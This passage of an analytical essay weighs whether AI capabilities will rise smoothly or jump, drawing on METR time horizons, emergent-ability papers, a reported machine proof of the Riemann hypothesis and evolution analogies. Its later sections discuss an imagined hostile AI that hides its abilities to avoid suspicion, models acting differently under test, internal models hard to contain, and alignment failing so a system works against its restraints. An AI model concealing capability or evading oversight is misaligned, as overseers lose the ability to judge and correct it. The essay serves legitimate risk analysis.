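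A simple calculation reproduces the effect. Suppose a project has 1,000 steps and one mistake ruins it. If an AI gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the project with probability *p*<sup>1000</sup>.

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of completing 1,000 steps | Number of steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.00004 | 69 |
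| 0.999 | 0.37 | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 0.90 | 6,931 |

Neither single-step accuracy nor the rate of completed projects helps much with prediction. A test of single steps would show an AI that started out excellent and improved by less than one percentage point, while a count of completed projects would show no successes, then a success rate of more than a third, then near certainty.

The gradualist can answer with the last column, which gives the number of steps in a row that the AI completes half the time, ln 0.5 / ln *p*. This number grows tenfold each time the error rate falls by a factor of ten, and it tracks progress even when the AI has no realistic chance of completing the whole project. Anyone watching it would have a year or so of warning. If it doubles every seven months, the chance of completing 1,000 steps takes about 19 months to rise from 1% to 50%. If it doubles every four months,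 that takes about 11 months.

That warning is useful only if people know roughly how many steps the dangerous project takes. If they think it takes 1,000 steps and it takes 100, the AI will be able to do it more than three doublings before they expect. Nobody has a reliable count of the steps needed to take over a country's computer networks, for example, and the count would depend on the method.

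The steps are also not independent in practice. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested language models on long sequences of simple operations and confirmed that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of task a model completes. But it also found that a model became more likely to make mistakes when its own earlier mistakes were in its context. Making the model larger did not fix this, but letting it reason before answering did. A change of method can therefore make the task length jump, even if ordinary training had been raising it steadily. An AI that learned to find and undo its mistakes would gain even more, because one wrong step would no longer ruin the project.

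### How much a smooth record should change anyone's mind

Smooth trends are weak evidence against a decisive jump, as a hypothetical example illustrates. Suppose someone thinks a jump and a gradual transition are equally likely. They might put the chance of seeing smooth trends so far at 95% if the transition will be gradual and 85% if there will be a jump, since people who expect a jump mostly expect little warning.

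To apply Bayes's rule, we multiply the starting probability of each view by the probability of smooth trends under that view, then rescale the results to add up to 1. This gives 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 for a jump and 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 for a gradual transition, so the probability of a jump falls from 50% to 0.425 / 0.9, or about 47%. If smooth trends had been only 30% likely under the jump view, the probability of a jump would have fallen to 24%.

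If each year were an independent test, ten years of the same evidence would lower the 50% to about 25%. But the years are not independent, because whatever kept the curve smooth last year, such as steadily growing spending on computing power, is probably still keeping it smooth this year.

Smooth trends are strong evidence against the view that AI will often make large jumps, and they also count against the idea that a jump has already happened on the measure in question. They are only weak evidence against Soares's prediction of a single late jump in a kind of system that doesn't exist yet.

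Trends can also break when their causes change. One commenter on the exchange gave the example of the Phillips curve, a pattern in which inflation was high when unemployment was low. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps explained in the late 1960s why it should break down, and in the recession of 1973–75 inflation and unemployment were both high. Gradualists can answer that nobody was working to keep the Phillips curve on trend, whereas thousands of people are working to improve AI. The same commenter then proposed Sputnik, whose rocket could carry a bomb much further than earlier rockets could, at a time when governments badly wanted that ability. Someone replied that its range was only about twice that of a Second World War bomber, so whether it was a jump depends on whether the trend should include bombers.

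### Emergent abilities

AI researchers had a similar dispute. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one of their examples, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on adding three-digit numbers, but a version with 13 billion weights scored much higher.

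Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent jumps came from two scoring methods that give no partial credit. One counts an answer as correct only if every character is right. A model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time gets the whole answer right about 3% of the time, and one that gets each digit right 90% of the time does so 59% of the time. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for nearly correct answers, the models improved smoothly. The team also made vision models appear to gain abilities suddenly just by choosing how to score them.

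This is good evidence that many jumps in test scores don't reflect jumps inside the model, but the jumps can still matter. An accountant can't use a total with one wrong digit, and a program that can almost break into a server doesn't get in. A smooth measure helps with forecasting only if someone chooses it before the ability appears, and Schaeffer and colleagues chose theirs afterwards.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found another source of jumps. They trained many copies of small models that differed only in their random starting points. On some tasks, the copies either learned the skill or didn't, with few in between. The share that succeeded changed gradually with model size. The probability of success can therefore change smoothly even though each model either has the skill or lacks it.

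This helps Yudkowsky's side more than the argument about scoring hurts it. A company usually trains its largest model only once because each attempt is expensive, so it sees only whether that model has the skill, not the smooth probability. But the experiments used small models on narrow tasks, so at most they suggest that a single ability could appear abruptly. They don't suggest that many abilities would appear together, as Soares expects.

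### Time horizons

The measure closest to the last column of the table comes from METR. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimated how long a task could be before an AI system failed it half the time. METR calls this length the system's time horizon. The time horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and somewhat faster from 2024 on, reaching about an hour in early 2025.

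The long run of steady doubling is among the best evidence for Christiano's view. It covers several generations of models from competing companies, and it continued when developers began training models to reason at length, which many people regarded as a new method. The doubling time shortened, but no model had a horizon ten times its predecessor's.

The measure becomes less precise as AI systems improve. In February 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, but said the true figure could be anywhere between 6 and 98 hours. The model could already do nearly all of METR's tasks, so few were left that could distinguish it from a better system. The top of the range is about 16 times the bottom, or four doublings, so a tenfold jump could have gone undetected.

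Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to make because METR has to pay people to spend days or weeks on each one. And if Byrnes is right that programming is a poor guide to other fields, AI could improve smoothly at programming while suddenly getting better at persuasion or military planning.

### AI's share of AI research

Christiano and Yudkowsky cared most about how much AI contributes to improving AI. In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of this contribution for its own research and development. Using ratings made by its own models, it calculated that Claude led 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February.

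That is a large change in six months, but two figures can't determine the shape of a curve. A straight line through them reaches 90% after about another fifteen months. An S-shaped curve, the usual pattern when a new technology replaces an old one, reaches it in under six months. Both trends are smooth, but they imply very different amounts of time to prepare. The estimate also depends on AI systems judging how much of the work an AI system led, and nobody has much experience measuring that.

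In October, Google DeepMind reported that its internal index of AI capabilities had been rising steadily and that it saw no significant acceleration of its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. In late November, however, DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains.

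The reports can be reconciled. In the equation above, if AI supplies 26% of the total rate of progress, then humans supply the other 74%, and progress is 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast as humans alone would make it. Such an increase would be hard to see in a noisy index, particularly if spending on computing power was changing at the same time. The true effect might be smaller, since AI could lead a quarter of the work without producing a quarter of the progress. A steady index therefore rules out an explosion already under way at the company, but not a growing contribution from AI that will later dominate.

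The same arithmetic also supports Christiano. If AI's contribution grows through 26%, 50% and 75%, people inside the companies will see it reach each figure. At 75%, progress would be four times as fast as with humans alone. The arithmetic doesn't determine whether that growth would take years or weeks.

### The Riemann hypothesis and other missed forecasts

One of the events that Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed in 2021 has now happened. Yudkowsky suggested that a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, arriving before AI had much effect on world growth, would fit his picture of the future better than Christiano's. Christiano gave it a one-in-three chance of coming before sustained world growth of 7% a year, and said it wouldn't surprise him much. Yudkowsky put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at perhaps 65% if a long time remained, and 40% if only about five years did.

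On November 20, 2026, three months after Claude's earlier attempt had failed, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. World growth was still far below 7% at the time.

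Taken at face value, the old probabilities favour Yudkowsky's view by a factor of between 1.2 and 2. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely would now give Yudkowsky's between 55% and 66%, a real but modest shift for so striking an event. Christiano had always said he didn't know where formal mathematics ranked among the useful things AI might learn to do, and AI learned it before many more mundane and more profitable ones.

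The ability grew quickly through a series of public stages, but informed people still misjudged the timing of the next one by years. Williams reports that superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another of the famous Millennium Prize Problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. The public stages included three announcements by OpenAI. In May it announced the solution of a fairly well-known problem posed by Paul Erdős, in September a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and in October 706 significant results at once.

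In remarks quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Yudkowsky warns that the methods behind the proof should generalize to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Williams considers this possibility and also the opposite one, that skill in mathematics and programming may not extend far beyond them. Models could then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The proof alone doesn't show which is right, because Lean made mathematics unusually easy to test.

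Missed forecasts were common well beyond mathematics. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about AI and found that nearly everyone had underestimated its progress. AI experts did better than superforecasters and the public, but their forecasts were also too low. Only the leaders of AI companies overestimated progress, and only slightly. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

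Some of the surprises fit Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd counted $100 billion by July. Christiano had predicted that AI would become steadily more valuable across many industries and attract rapidly growing investment. Yudkowsky thought a few products might be very profitable, but that regulation would keep AI out of most of the economy.

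A trend can look smooth in hindsight even if almost nobody predicted it correctly. Forecasters have to decide which measure to follow, how steep the curve is and at what point on it something important will happen, and a mistake about any of these could leave years less warning than expected. For governments and companies trying to prepare, such a mistake could do as much harm as a real discontinuity.

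### Models the public cannot see

Another weakness of all public trends is that they include only the systems that companies choose to show. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies had internal models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

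A delay of a few months matters a lot when progress is this fast. If a company's best internal model is six months ahead of its public one, and time horizons double every four months, the internal model can handle tasks nearly three times as long. If the company then held back two or three generations in a row, the public curve would flatten while the internal one kept rising. Outsiders would see a jump when the company released a model, or when something went wrong with an unreleased one.

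In 2021, Yudkowsky expected such a gap, saying that research prototypes would be much more advanced than anything on sale. Christiano's argument depends on the opposite, because worse versions of a powerful AI can transform the economy only if companies sell them or use them widely. If a company used its best models mainly for its own AI research, economic trends would track AI capabilities less closely.

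An AI might also hide its abilities from the company that built it. Alexander imagines a hostile AI whose IQ starts at 200 and doubles every six months, and which needs an IQ of 800 to build a decisive weapon. Its best strategy is to do nothing suspicious for a year and seem less capable than it is. During that year, test scores and economic growth would both understate its progress. Real systems sometimes behave differently when they suspect a test, which limits what a company can learn even from its own internal curves. How often this happens is a question about alignment.

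The companies might still see a jump coming, because they know how their unreleased models score and how much of their research AI is doing. DeepMind's index, for example, could show the curve bending early. But these are internal figures. Anthropic and DeepMind published some of theirs in the autumn of 2026, using different scales and methods that can't be compared directly, and outsiders will learn of the next change only when a company decides to report it.

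## Does human evolution show that capabilities jump?

A single late jump could still follow smooth trends, but the trends are no reason to expect one. Soares expects one because of human evolution, which he regards as the only real example we have of intelligence being developed.

Natural selection works in small steps. In each generation, some versions of genes become slightly more common and others slightly rarer. Yet this continuous process produced humans, and with them the sharp bend in airspeed and cargo capacity that Soares points to. Selection never favoured those abilities directly. Humans landed on the Moon without many generations in which the worst rocket engineers died young, because brains that had evolved for other work turned out to be good enough. Gradient descent also works in small steps, and Soares thinks it could likewise produce a sudden leap. (His argument from contraception,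 that alignment fails to carry over, is a separate inference.)

The rise of human capabilities looks sudden on the timescale of evolution but slow on the timescale of human lives. Animals have existed for about 600 million years, and *Homo sapiens* for about 300,000. If the history of animals were a 100-day training run, our species would appear in the last 72 minutes and farming would begin in the last three. But people first flew in 1783, in a balloon, after some 10,000 generations with brains of about the modern size. The curves that Soares mentions therefore bent long after brains reached that size, and at least part of the bend must be due to something that built up in the meantime, most obviously culture.

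### What selection favoured

Christiano (2018) had already answered a version of this argument in *Takeoff speeds*. He has called the comparison between chimpanzees and humans the best argument for a fast takeoff, though he still finds it weak. A chimpanzee's success hardly depends on designing technology, doing science or building up culture, so selection did little to improve those abilities. There may have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at all of them, but those changes would have spread only if they also helped chimpanzees in their everyday lives.

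Selection also doesn't favor traits for their future benefits. Shared knowledge is very useful to a group over many generations, but the individual who passes it on gains very little, and selection acts mainly on individuals. When circumstances change, a skill that brought no advantage can quickly start to bring a large one. Evolution can then produce very fast improvement on a measure it had barely affected before.

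Christiano says something like this happens within single training runs, but he doesn't expect it from AI developers as a whole, because they want useful systems from the beginning. He therefore expects the usefulness of AI to rise steadily, even if features that nobody is trying to improve jump.

One reader explained the idea with the example of a student who learns abstract algebra unusually fast after years of studying physics. A graph of her skill at algebra would show a jump, but a graph of her skill at physics wouldn't. We can learn from the jump what she had been studying, but very little about algebra.

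Christiano also limits how much the human case could change anyone's mind. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that his explanation is right and humans would have appeared suddenly even if intelligence normally improves smoothly. Then a general tendency for intelligence to jump would make the human jump at most three times as likely. Someone who initially gave such a tendency a 50% chance could raise that to at most 75%.

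In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance. He says Christiano notes that conditions were different for evolution, then assumes smoothness without deriving it from anything. Yudkowsky thinks we can learn something more definite from evolution. Selection gave our ancestors brains for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting each other, and the same kind of brain later mastered the physics, chemistry and metallurgy needed for a nuclear power plant. Selection can add only so many genes in a few million years, so he concludes that there must be a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain that makes it capable in a huge number of new fields, and that AI developers might come across something similar.

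This point holds even if Christiano's explanation is right, because a very general design lay a short distance from a much narrower one, whatever selection was favouring. But we can't infer from this whether AI developers will cross that distance in one step or find more gradual routes first. Yudkowsky accepts that generality should develop somewhat differently when people aim for it directly, and that gradient descent has opened another route, through systems that know shallow patterns in many fields.

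In a follow-up discussion, he restated Christiano's position as an analogy with aircraft. On this view, evolution built a jet engine by accident, because slower flight had brought no benefit along the way, whereas an industry that makes money from speed would build propeller planes first. Yudkowsky agrees with a weak version of this, and described GPT-3 as a paper aeroplane. He doubts that the propeller planes would have time to double the world economy before someone built the jet.

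AI systems have since become much more general through a long series of public releases, which favours Christiano's view that there would be intermediate systems. It doesn't show that the series will continue until systems can do everything humans do.

### Ngo on chimpanzees and researchers

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo writes that he thinks Christiano's reply depends on two claims. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. The second is that humans will continually pursue every simple change that would make AI much more powerful. He gives the first a 50% chance of being true and the second 30%.

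Chimpanzees have good memories and manage complicated social lives, but they are poor at imitation and teaching and have nothing like language. Even parrots, which can form words, have no simple language of their own. Ngo's leading explanation, to which he gives a 45% probability, is that selection did not directly favour cultural skills, a view similar to Christiano's. An animal that can talk gains nothing unless another can understand it. Speakers may also lie, and listeners may never repay honest ones. But many altruistic behaviours in animals evolved despite the same difficulties, perhaps because they began among relatives. If simple culture would have been even more useful to animals, it is odd that it never started in the same way.

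He gives 40% to the possibility that culture is of little use until a species' other mental and social skills are good enough, and 15% to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex for a less capable species to acquire. Either would make a jump in AI more likely. If an ability becomes valuable, or easy to add, only once several others exist, steady work on those others could lead to a rapid gain, even if developers had wanted that ability all along.

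One of Ngo's reasons is mathematical. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, and the skill dies out at the first failure. The average number of people in the chain, counting the first teacher, is 1/(1 − *p*), which gives 10 people at 90%, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. A modest improvement in copying can therefore make a skill last much longer and give people more time to improve it. He cites work by Lewis and Laland in which the value of culture rose steeply with the accuracy of copying.

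A reader objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others. Catching a fish might become teachable long before building a house does, so the total number of skills could grow smoothly even if each one became teachable abruptly. Ngo agreed that his own argument was not conclusive, but thought accuracy would matter more where skills build on each other. The formula supports a steep rise better than a sudden one, because there is no threshold between 90% and 95% and anyone who measured *p* could predict the longer chains.

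Ngo is more doubtful about AI researchers. He thinks they might overlook a simple improvement for years, or dismiss it, as much of the field dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early type in their book *Perceptrons*. He suspects that people who had never seen an animal learn from culture would not have predicted how much culture could help chimpanzees.

Big ideas rarely cause sharp jumps in other technologies, but Ngo thinks AI may be different because computing power grows so quickly. If a new idea substitutes for computing power, growth in computing power smooths out the effects of irregular discoveries. If the idea makes computing power more effective, a late discovery has a larger effect than an early one because it has more computing power to act on. Ngo leans toward the second possibility for modern AI but is very uncertain.

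Developers might also fail to train for an ability they want. For example, they might reward AI systems for tasks that are easy to measure and hope that broader intelligence emerges, as it partly did with GPT-3. Ngo calls this capabilities misspecification. The developers' intentions would then do little to prevent a jump, because training, like evolution, would be selecting for something else.

If both of Christiano's claims have to be true, and they are independent, the chance is only 15% by Ngo's own figures. One reader asked why Ngo had then moved only slightly toward a very fast takeoff. Ngo answered that each further level of detail made him less confident that he was still arguing about the right thing, which is a sensible reason for caution. He also thought the two claims were too closely connected to estimate separately.

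Christiano's argument is about what a process selects for, not how cleverly it selects. On this view, even rather dim researchers would make steady progress in usefulness if they kept choosing the more useful systems. Ngo replied with a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys for thousands of generations, always choosing those that seem closest to building a technological civilisation. Christiano would expect the monkeys to progress much more smoothly than our ancestors did, while Ngo leaned slightly toward expecting a jump similar to our ancestors'.

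Nobody can run that experiment, but AI development resembles the breeder's selection more than natural selection. Researchers already know about continual learning, the best-known candidate for a missing ability. Ngo's worry applies better to an idea that nobody is discussing yet, which is hard to assess.

Jaan Tallinn, an investor and co-founder of Skype, argued that if slightly more general intelligence brings such huge gains, evolution should have kept increasing it. Instead, evolution seems to have stalled for at least 10,000 generations while people slowly accumulated the knowledge they needed to build machines. Tallinn took this as some evidence that capabilities do not rise very steeply with general intelligence. One answer is that 10,000 generations is a short time for evolution. Another is that culture began to change so much faster than genes that further progress came mostly from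 culture.

### Pope's arithmetic

Pope attributes the jump in human capabilities to culture. Over their lifetimes, the brains of one generation of animals collectively make many billions of small updates as they learn, but in Pope's account everything they learned is lost when they die. The next generation gets a slightly different mix of genes and starts learning again from the beginning. Humans, through culture, pass some of what they have learned to their children, who can improve on it and pass it on again.

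To estimate how much difference this makes, he assumes that a brain makes two updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds. One brain then makes roughly 1.26 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one. He next assumes that only 1 part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the lasting stock of culture:

2 × 630,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 126,000

Culture therefore advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes. The assumption about how much learning survives sounds very modest, since each generation has to preserve only one ten-thousandth of what one person learns in 20 years, or about 17.5 hours of learning.

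The calculation also assumes that one brain update is worth as much as one generation of natural selection. Pope thinks this probably undervalues the brain, which he expects to learn more efficiently than evolution. But a single update might only improve someone's balance a little or sharpen the memory of a face, whereas a generation of selection combines the results of every life and death in a population. If a brain update is worth a thousandth of a generation of selection, culture is only 126 times as fast as evolution, and if it is worth 1/126,000, culture is no faster. On the other hand, counting only one brain understates culture's speed, since thousands of people are learning at once, although most of them learn the same things.

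History suggests that the advantage was much smaller at first. At 100,000 times the speed of genes, a thousand years of culture would equal 100 million years of genetic evolution. Yet people lived by hunting and gathering for nearly all of the past 300,000 years, and for much of that time their tools changed slowly. Early humans may have preserved far less than Pope assumes, or what they preserved may have been of limited use until they had more. Pope's figure of 100,000 is not a measurement, though his argument could hold even if the real number were much smaller.

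On this account, brains improved smoothly, but the improvement made little difference until culture could store what they learned. For hundreds of millions of years, brains had been learning far more than any species could pass on. This overhang allowed human capabilities to jump without a sudden improvement in the brain.

Pope sees no comparable overhang in AI. A developer who imitated evolution would start huge numbers of small models, let each one learn for billions of steps, delete them all and then slightly adjust the design for the next batch. Real developers put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the model that comes out. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power, so it could make many of its design choices with little computing power. Pope doubts that all the tuning for GPT-4 used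 as much as the final run.

He also looked at experiments that deliberately put one learning process inside another. In one well-known method, the inner process used 10 to 40 times as much computing power as the outer one. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner process and got about the same performance. He argues that giving the inner process a billion times as many resources as the outer one would be a terrible use of money, even for a company that cared only about capabilities.

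Companies usually train a new model from scratch, which looks a little like a generation dying. But each leading model uses far more computing power than the one before. If every model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used about 11% as much as the newest. Recovering everything from their training would be like extending the newest model's training by about 11%.

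### Landmines for hubcaps

To repeat the human jump by the same mechanism, Pope says, an AI developer would have to do all of the following:

1. Deliberately create an obvious inner optimizer, whose own training objective does not mention human values.
2. Give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer optimizer.
3. Let it run freely, without supervision, limits or intervention from the outer optimizer.

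The inner optimizer here is the brain's basic learning process. Its objective is the mix of prediction and reward that drives human learning, which does not include genetic fitness. Only the enormous difference in optimization power is directly relevant to a jump in capabilities, while the objective and the lack of supervision matter more for alignment.

Pope compares this to a car company, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode. Another manufacturer worries that its own cars will start exploding as they become more powerful, though none of its prototypes has. It finds that EVO-Inc. is run by insane space clowns who fitted landmines in place of hubcaps. The other manufacturer can learn practically nothing from this. It does have to stop fuel tanks from catching fire in a crash, but studying EVO-Inc. might lead it to put armour between the driver and the wheels instead, which wouldn't prevent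 those fires.

In his response to Pope, Mowshowitz argues in detail that these conditions are far too strict. He says that if an inner optimizer appears, it doesn't matter whether anyone created it deliberately. He also asks why it would need to be billions of times more powerful, when being better at the relevant work might be enough. The outer process wouldn't have to leave it entirely alone either, since weak supervision could also fail. He adds that if EVO-Inc. had dominated the market and built the world's best cars until recently, its landmines would be a good reason to worry about how large companies make decisions.

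Pope replied that his conditions apply only to a jump with the same cause as the human one, and that he hadn't claimed this was the only way AI could become dangerous. This answers the objection that the conditions are too strict, but it also limits his conclusion to that kind of jump. Another critic pointed out that Soares's argument is about what happens once a system reaches roughly human ability and can reflect on itself, deceive people and have original ideas. It doesn't depend on any particular ratio of computing power. If those abilities are enough to set off a rapid gain, evolution was only one way of reaching them, and the absence of Pope's conditions is only weak evidence against a jump in AI capabilities.

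### Kulveit's alternatives

Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks Pope gets the biology wrong. He responded partly because Pope's essay had won first prize in a contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy, and he felt many readers would accept its account of evolution without checking it.

Animals had many ways to pass on information before humans existed. Parents teach their young, and the young imitate them. Mothers affect their offspring through hormones and conditions in the womb. Animals also pass on helpful microbes, chemical marks that change how genes work, and altered surroundings such as beaver dams. Monkeys have mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another monkey do the same. In the two brain regions Kulveit mentions, about 10% of neurons behave this way. He takes this as a sign that monkeys already had the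 equipment to copy a great deal from each other. If Pope is right about how much they could gain by copying, it is suspicious that they gained so little.

A commenter on Kulveit's post answered that these channels are much weaker than speech. A dam changes the surroundings but doesn't teach the next beaver anything, and mirror neurons might help an animal copy an action without understanding why it works. The commenter suggested amending Pope's account slightly to say that some learning did survive, but animals had no way for each generation to improve on what the last one had learned. This seems fair, though it gives up the simpler claim that all learning was lost at death, and it makes the size of the overhang harder to calculate.

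Kulveit proposes instead that culture was a second search process, which ran on many brains at once and continued after those people died. People copy ideas and practices from one another, with changes, and the more successful ones spread. Once each idea was copied more than once on average, this search could continue indefinitely. It could find fire, symbolic language and trade far faster than genetic evolution could.

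Suppose everyone who knows a skill tries to teach it to two people, and each learns it with probability *p*. Each teacher then passes the skill to an average of 2*p* new people. If *p* is 45%, that average is 0.9 and the skill eventually dies out. If *p* is 55%, the average is 1.1 and the skill has a chance of spreading through the whole population. A gradual improvement in teaching that raises the average above one can therefore allow a skill to spread when it would otherwise have died out.

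Another thought experiment shows how capabilities could jump even if our ancestors could pass on enough information. In an imaginary world, anyone who repeats one exact string of 128 bits can cast a spell that raises their evolutionary fitness by 50%. The string holds about as much information as sixteen typed characters, so our ancestors could easily have taught it to their children if they had known it. But there are about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> such strings, and a nearly correct one does nothing. Whoever first came across the right one would suddenly gain an enormous advantage, with no warning in the earlier trend.

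Kulveit says we don't know whether our ancestors widened a channel, found something like the string, or changed in some other way. Studying living humans can't settle this, because thousands of generations of genetic evolution in a world full of culture have altered them. He notes that chihuahuas are much friendlier than wolves, but nobody would explain the origin of chihuahuas by untapped friendliness in wolves. Similarly, human children now absorb far more culture than young chimpanzees, but that doesn't show that this difference came first.

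This uncertainty weakens arguments both for and against jumps, and Kulveit is also sceptical of people who draw strong conclusions about jumps in AI from evolution. But he thinks a discontinuity is somewhat more likely if a powerful new search can start abruptly.

He also disputes Pope's claim that AI training has no large inefficiency left to exploit, pointing out that GPT-4 kept nothing from one chat to the next. The example is awkward for Pope because it matches his account of animals, in which learning also takes place and then disappears. Byrnes, who offers his own revised evolution analogy in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, also expects the danger to come from learning that lasts.

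Some of what AI systems work out is now preserved in their notes and in the training data of later models, but the loss might still be large. If a company used as much computing power to run its models as to train them, and could preserve everything they worked out, it would roughly double the computing power that goes into lasting learning, which is far less than a billionfold increase. But a model may learn more from an hour of work on a hard problem than from ordinary training with the same computing power, just as a brain update may be worth more or less than a generation of selection. Nobody has a good estimate of the ratio that matters, which is the value of what AI systems learn in use compared with the value of what they keep.

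### Farming and later jumps

A commenter on Pope's essay asked why there was more than one jump. The first came when humans became vastly more capable than related species, and Pope's theory of culture might explain it. But long after people had begun passing on knowledge, farming societies rapidly became far more capable than other human groups. The commenter suspected that general facts about human intelligence explain this, in which case something similar could happen with AI.

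Pope's theory can probably stretch to cover farming. Farming fed larger and denser populations, so more people were learning and each had more people to learn from. It eventually supported specialists and writing, which reduced how much knowledge was lost when someone died. The same bottleneck could have widened in stages. But in that case, removing the most obvious obstacle to progress didn't use up the overhang, and humans still had large, unexpected gains ahead of them. The fact that AI developers don't delete their models is therefore less reassuring than it first appears.

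Mowshowitz sees a longer series of stages, each shorter than the last. By his rough figures, *Homo sapiens* goes back hundreds of thousands of years, cultural transmission tens of thousands, farming civilisation thousands, industrial civilisation hundreds and the information age tens. If AI then took a few years to go from helping with research to vast superintelligence, the stages would keep shortening at about the same rate, and he says that pace would be sharp enough for him.

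A gradualist could also cite the series. Each period is about a tenth as long as the last, a fairly regular pattern, and a final stage lasting several years could meet Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff. The series suggests that AI could change the world much faster than industry did, but it gives little support to the idea that one system will far surpass all the others, because many people and societies took part in every earlier stage.

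### Whether the human case counts as evidence

Pope goes further than anyone else in this debate. He sees no reason to mention evolution when forecasting the speed of AI progress, even as an illustration, if we understand what caused the human jump and that cause is absent from AI development.

Mowshowitz thinks Pope's standard can't be right as a rule about evidence. If civilisation had developed slowly and steadily over millions of years, people would surely have taken this as a reason to expect slow and steady gains from AI. If that history would have lowered the probability of a jump, the history we actually have must raise it. He adds that any two cases differ somewhere in their causes, so Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from historical precedent.

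In reply, Pope said that he could hardly imagine the smooth history. He thinks rapid progress is practically certain once brains learn so much faster than genes change and people can pass on what they learn. If it hadn't happened, that would contradict nearly all his ideas about how learning systems improve, and he would need to know the details before he could say what it meant for AI. He also disputes that ignoring a precedent is unusual, because most facts are not evidence about most other facts. For example, the dust on his pillow is not evidence about North Korea's nuclear programme.

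He then put the disagreement in terms of conditional probabilities. Soares thinks there are general factors that make learning systems' capabilities jump. The human jump was almost certain if these factors exist, but Soares would have to say it was very unlikely if they don't, so the fact that it happened is strong evidence for them. Pope thinks the jump was almost certain either way, because of the special way evolution wasted what brains had learned, so it can't be evidence for or against the factors.

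The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the probability that human capabilities would have jumped even without general factors. Christiano's limit on the evidence uses the same probability. The table shows how much this probability matters, assuming that a jump was certain if the general factors exist.

| Chance of a human jump without general factors | Belief in general factors, starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
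|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 95% |
| 33% | 43% | 75% |
| 90% | 22% | 53% |
| 100% | 20% | 50% |

Mowshowitz eventually agreed that if evolution's path was as inevitable as Pope says, people should stop citing it and discuss whatever made it inevitable. The argument therefore depends on the premise that we understand why humans jumped, which Kulveit disputes. Pope's explanation is plausible, since culture clearly built up much faster than genes could change. But it isn't certain enough to justify the bottom row of the table, because other animals have weaker forms of cultural inheritance, farming began only after a long delay, and culture may have started with some rare discovery.

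Someone might be 60% confident in Pope's explanation and think that, if it is wrong, the jump had a 20% chance without general factors. They should then put the overall chance of the jump without general factors at 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 68%. On those numbers, the human case would raise a 20% belief in general factors to about 27%, and a 50% belief to about 60%. This is modest evidence for Soares's view, stronger than Pope allows but much weaker than a forecast of a sudden leap would require.

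Even if Pope's explanation is right, his other premise, that nothing similar applies to AI, still needs checking. Fossils and stone tools aren't evidence about that. Researchers would have to find out how much AI systems learn while they work, how much of it they lose, and how their abilities change when they start to keep it.

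## Why alignment might not carry over, and the case that it would

A jump in capabilities would be a sharp left turn only if the system's alignment also failed. Soares and Yudkowsky expect it to fail by default. Their main argument is that experience corrects a system's false beliefs but not its goals, so a system can become very competent while pursuing almost any goal. Once it is competent enough, they argue, it will see that the restraints its developers trained into it are in its way and will work against those restraints.

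### Reality hits back

Questions about how the world works have something like a single right answer. When a system gets one wrong, "reality hits back", as *AGI ruin* puts it, and training corrects the mistake. Many different goals, by contrast, are internally consistent, and training does not correct a goal that leads to the right behaviour in every training case, even if it would lead to terrible behaviour elsewhere.

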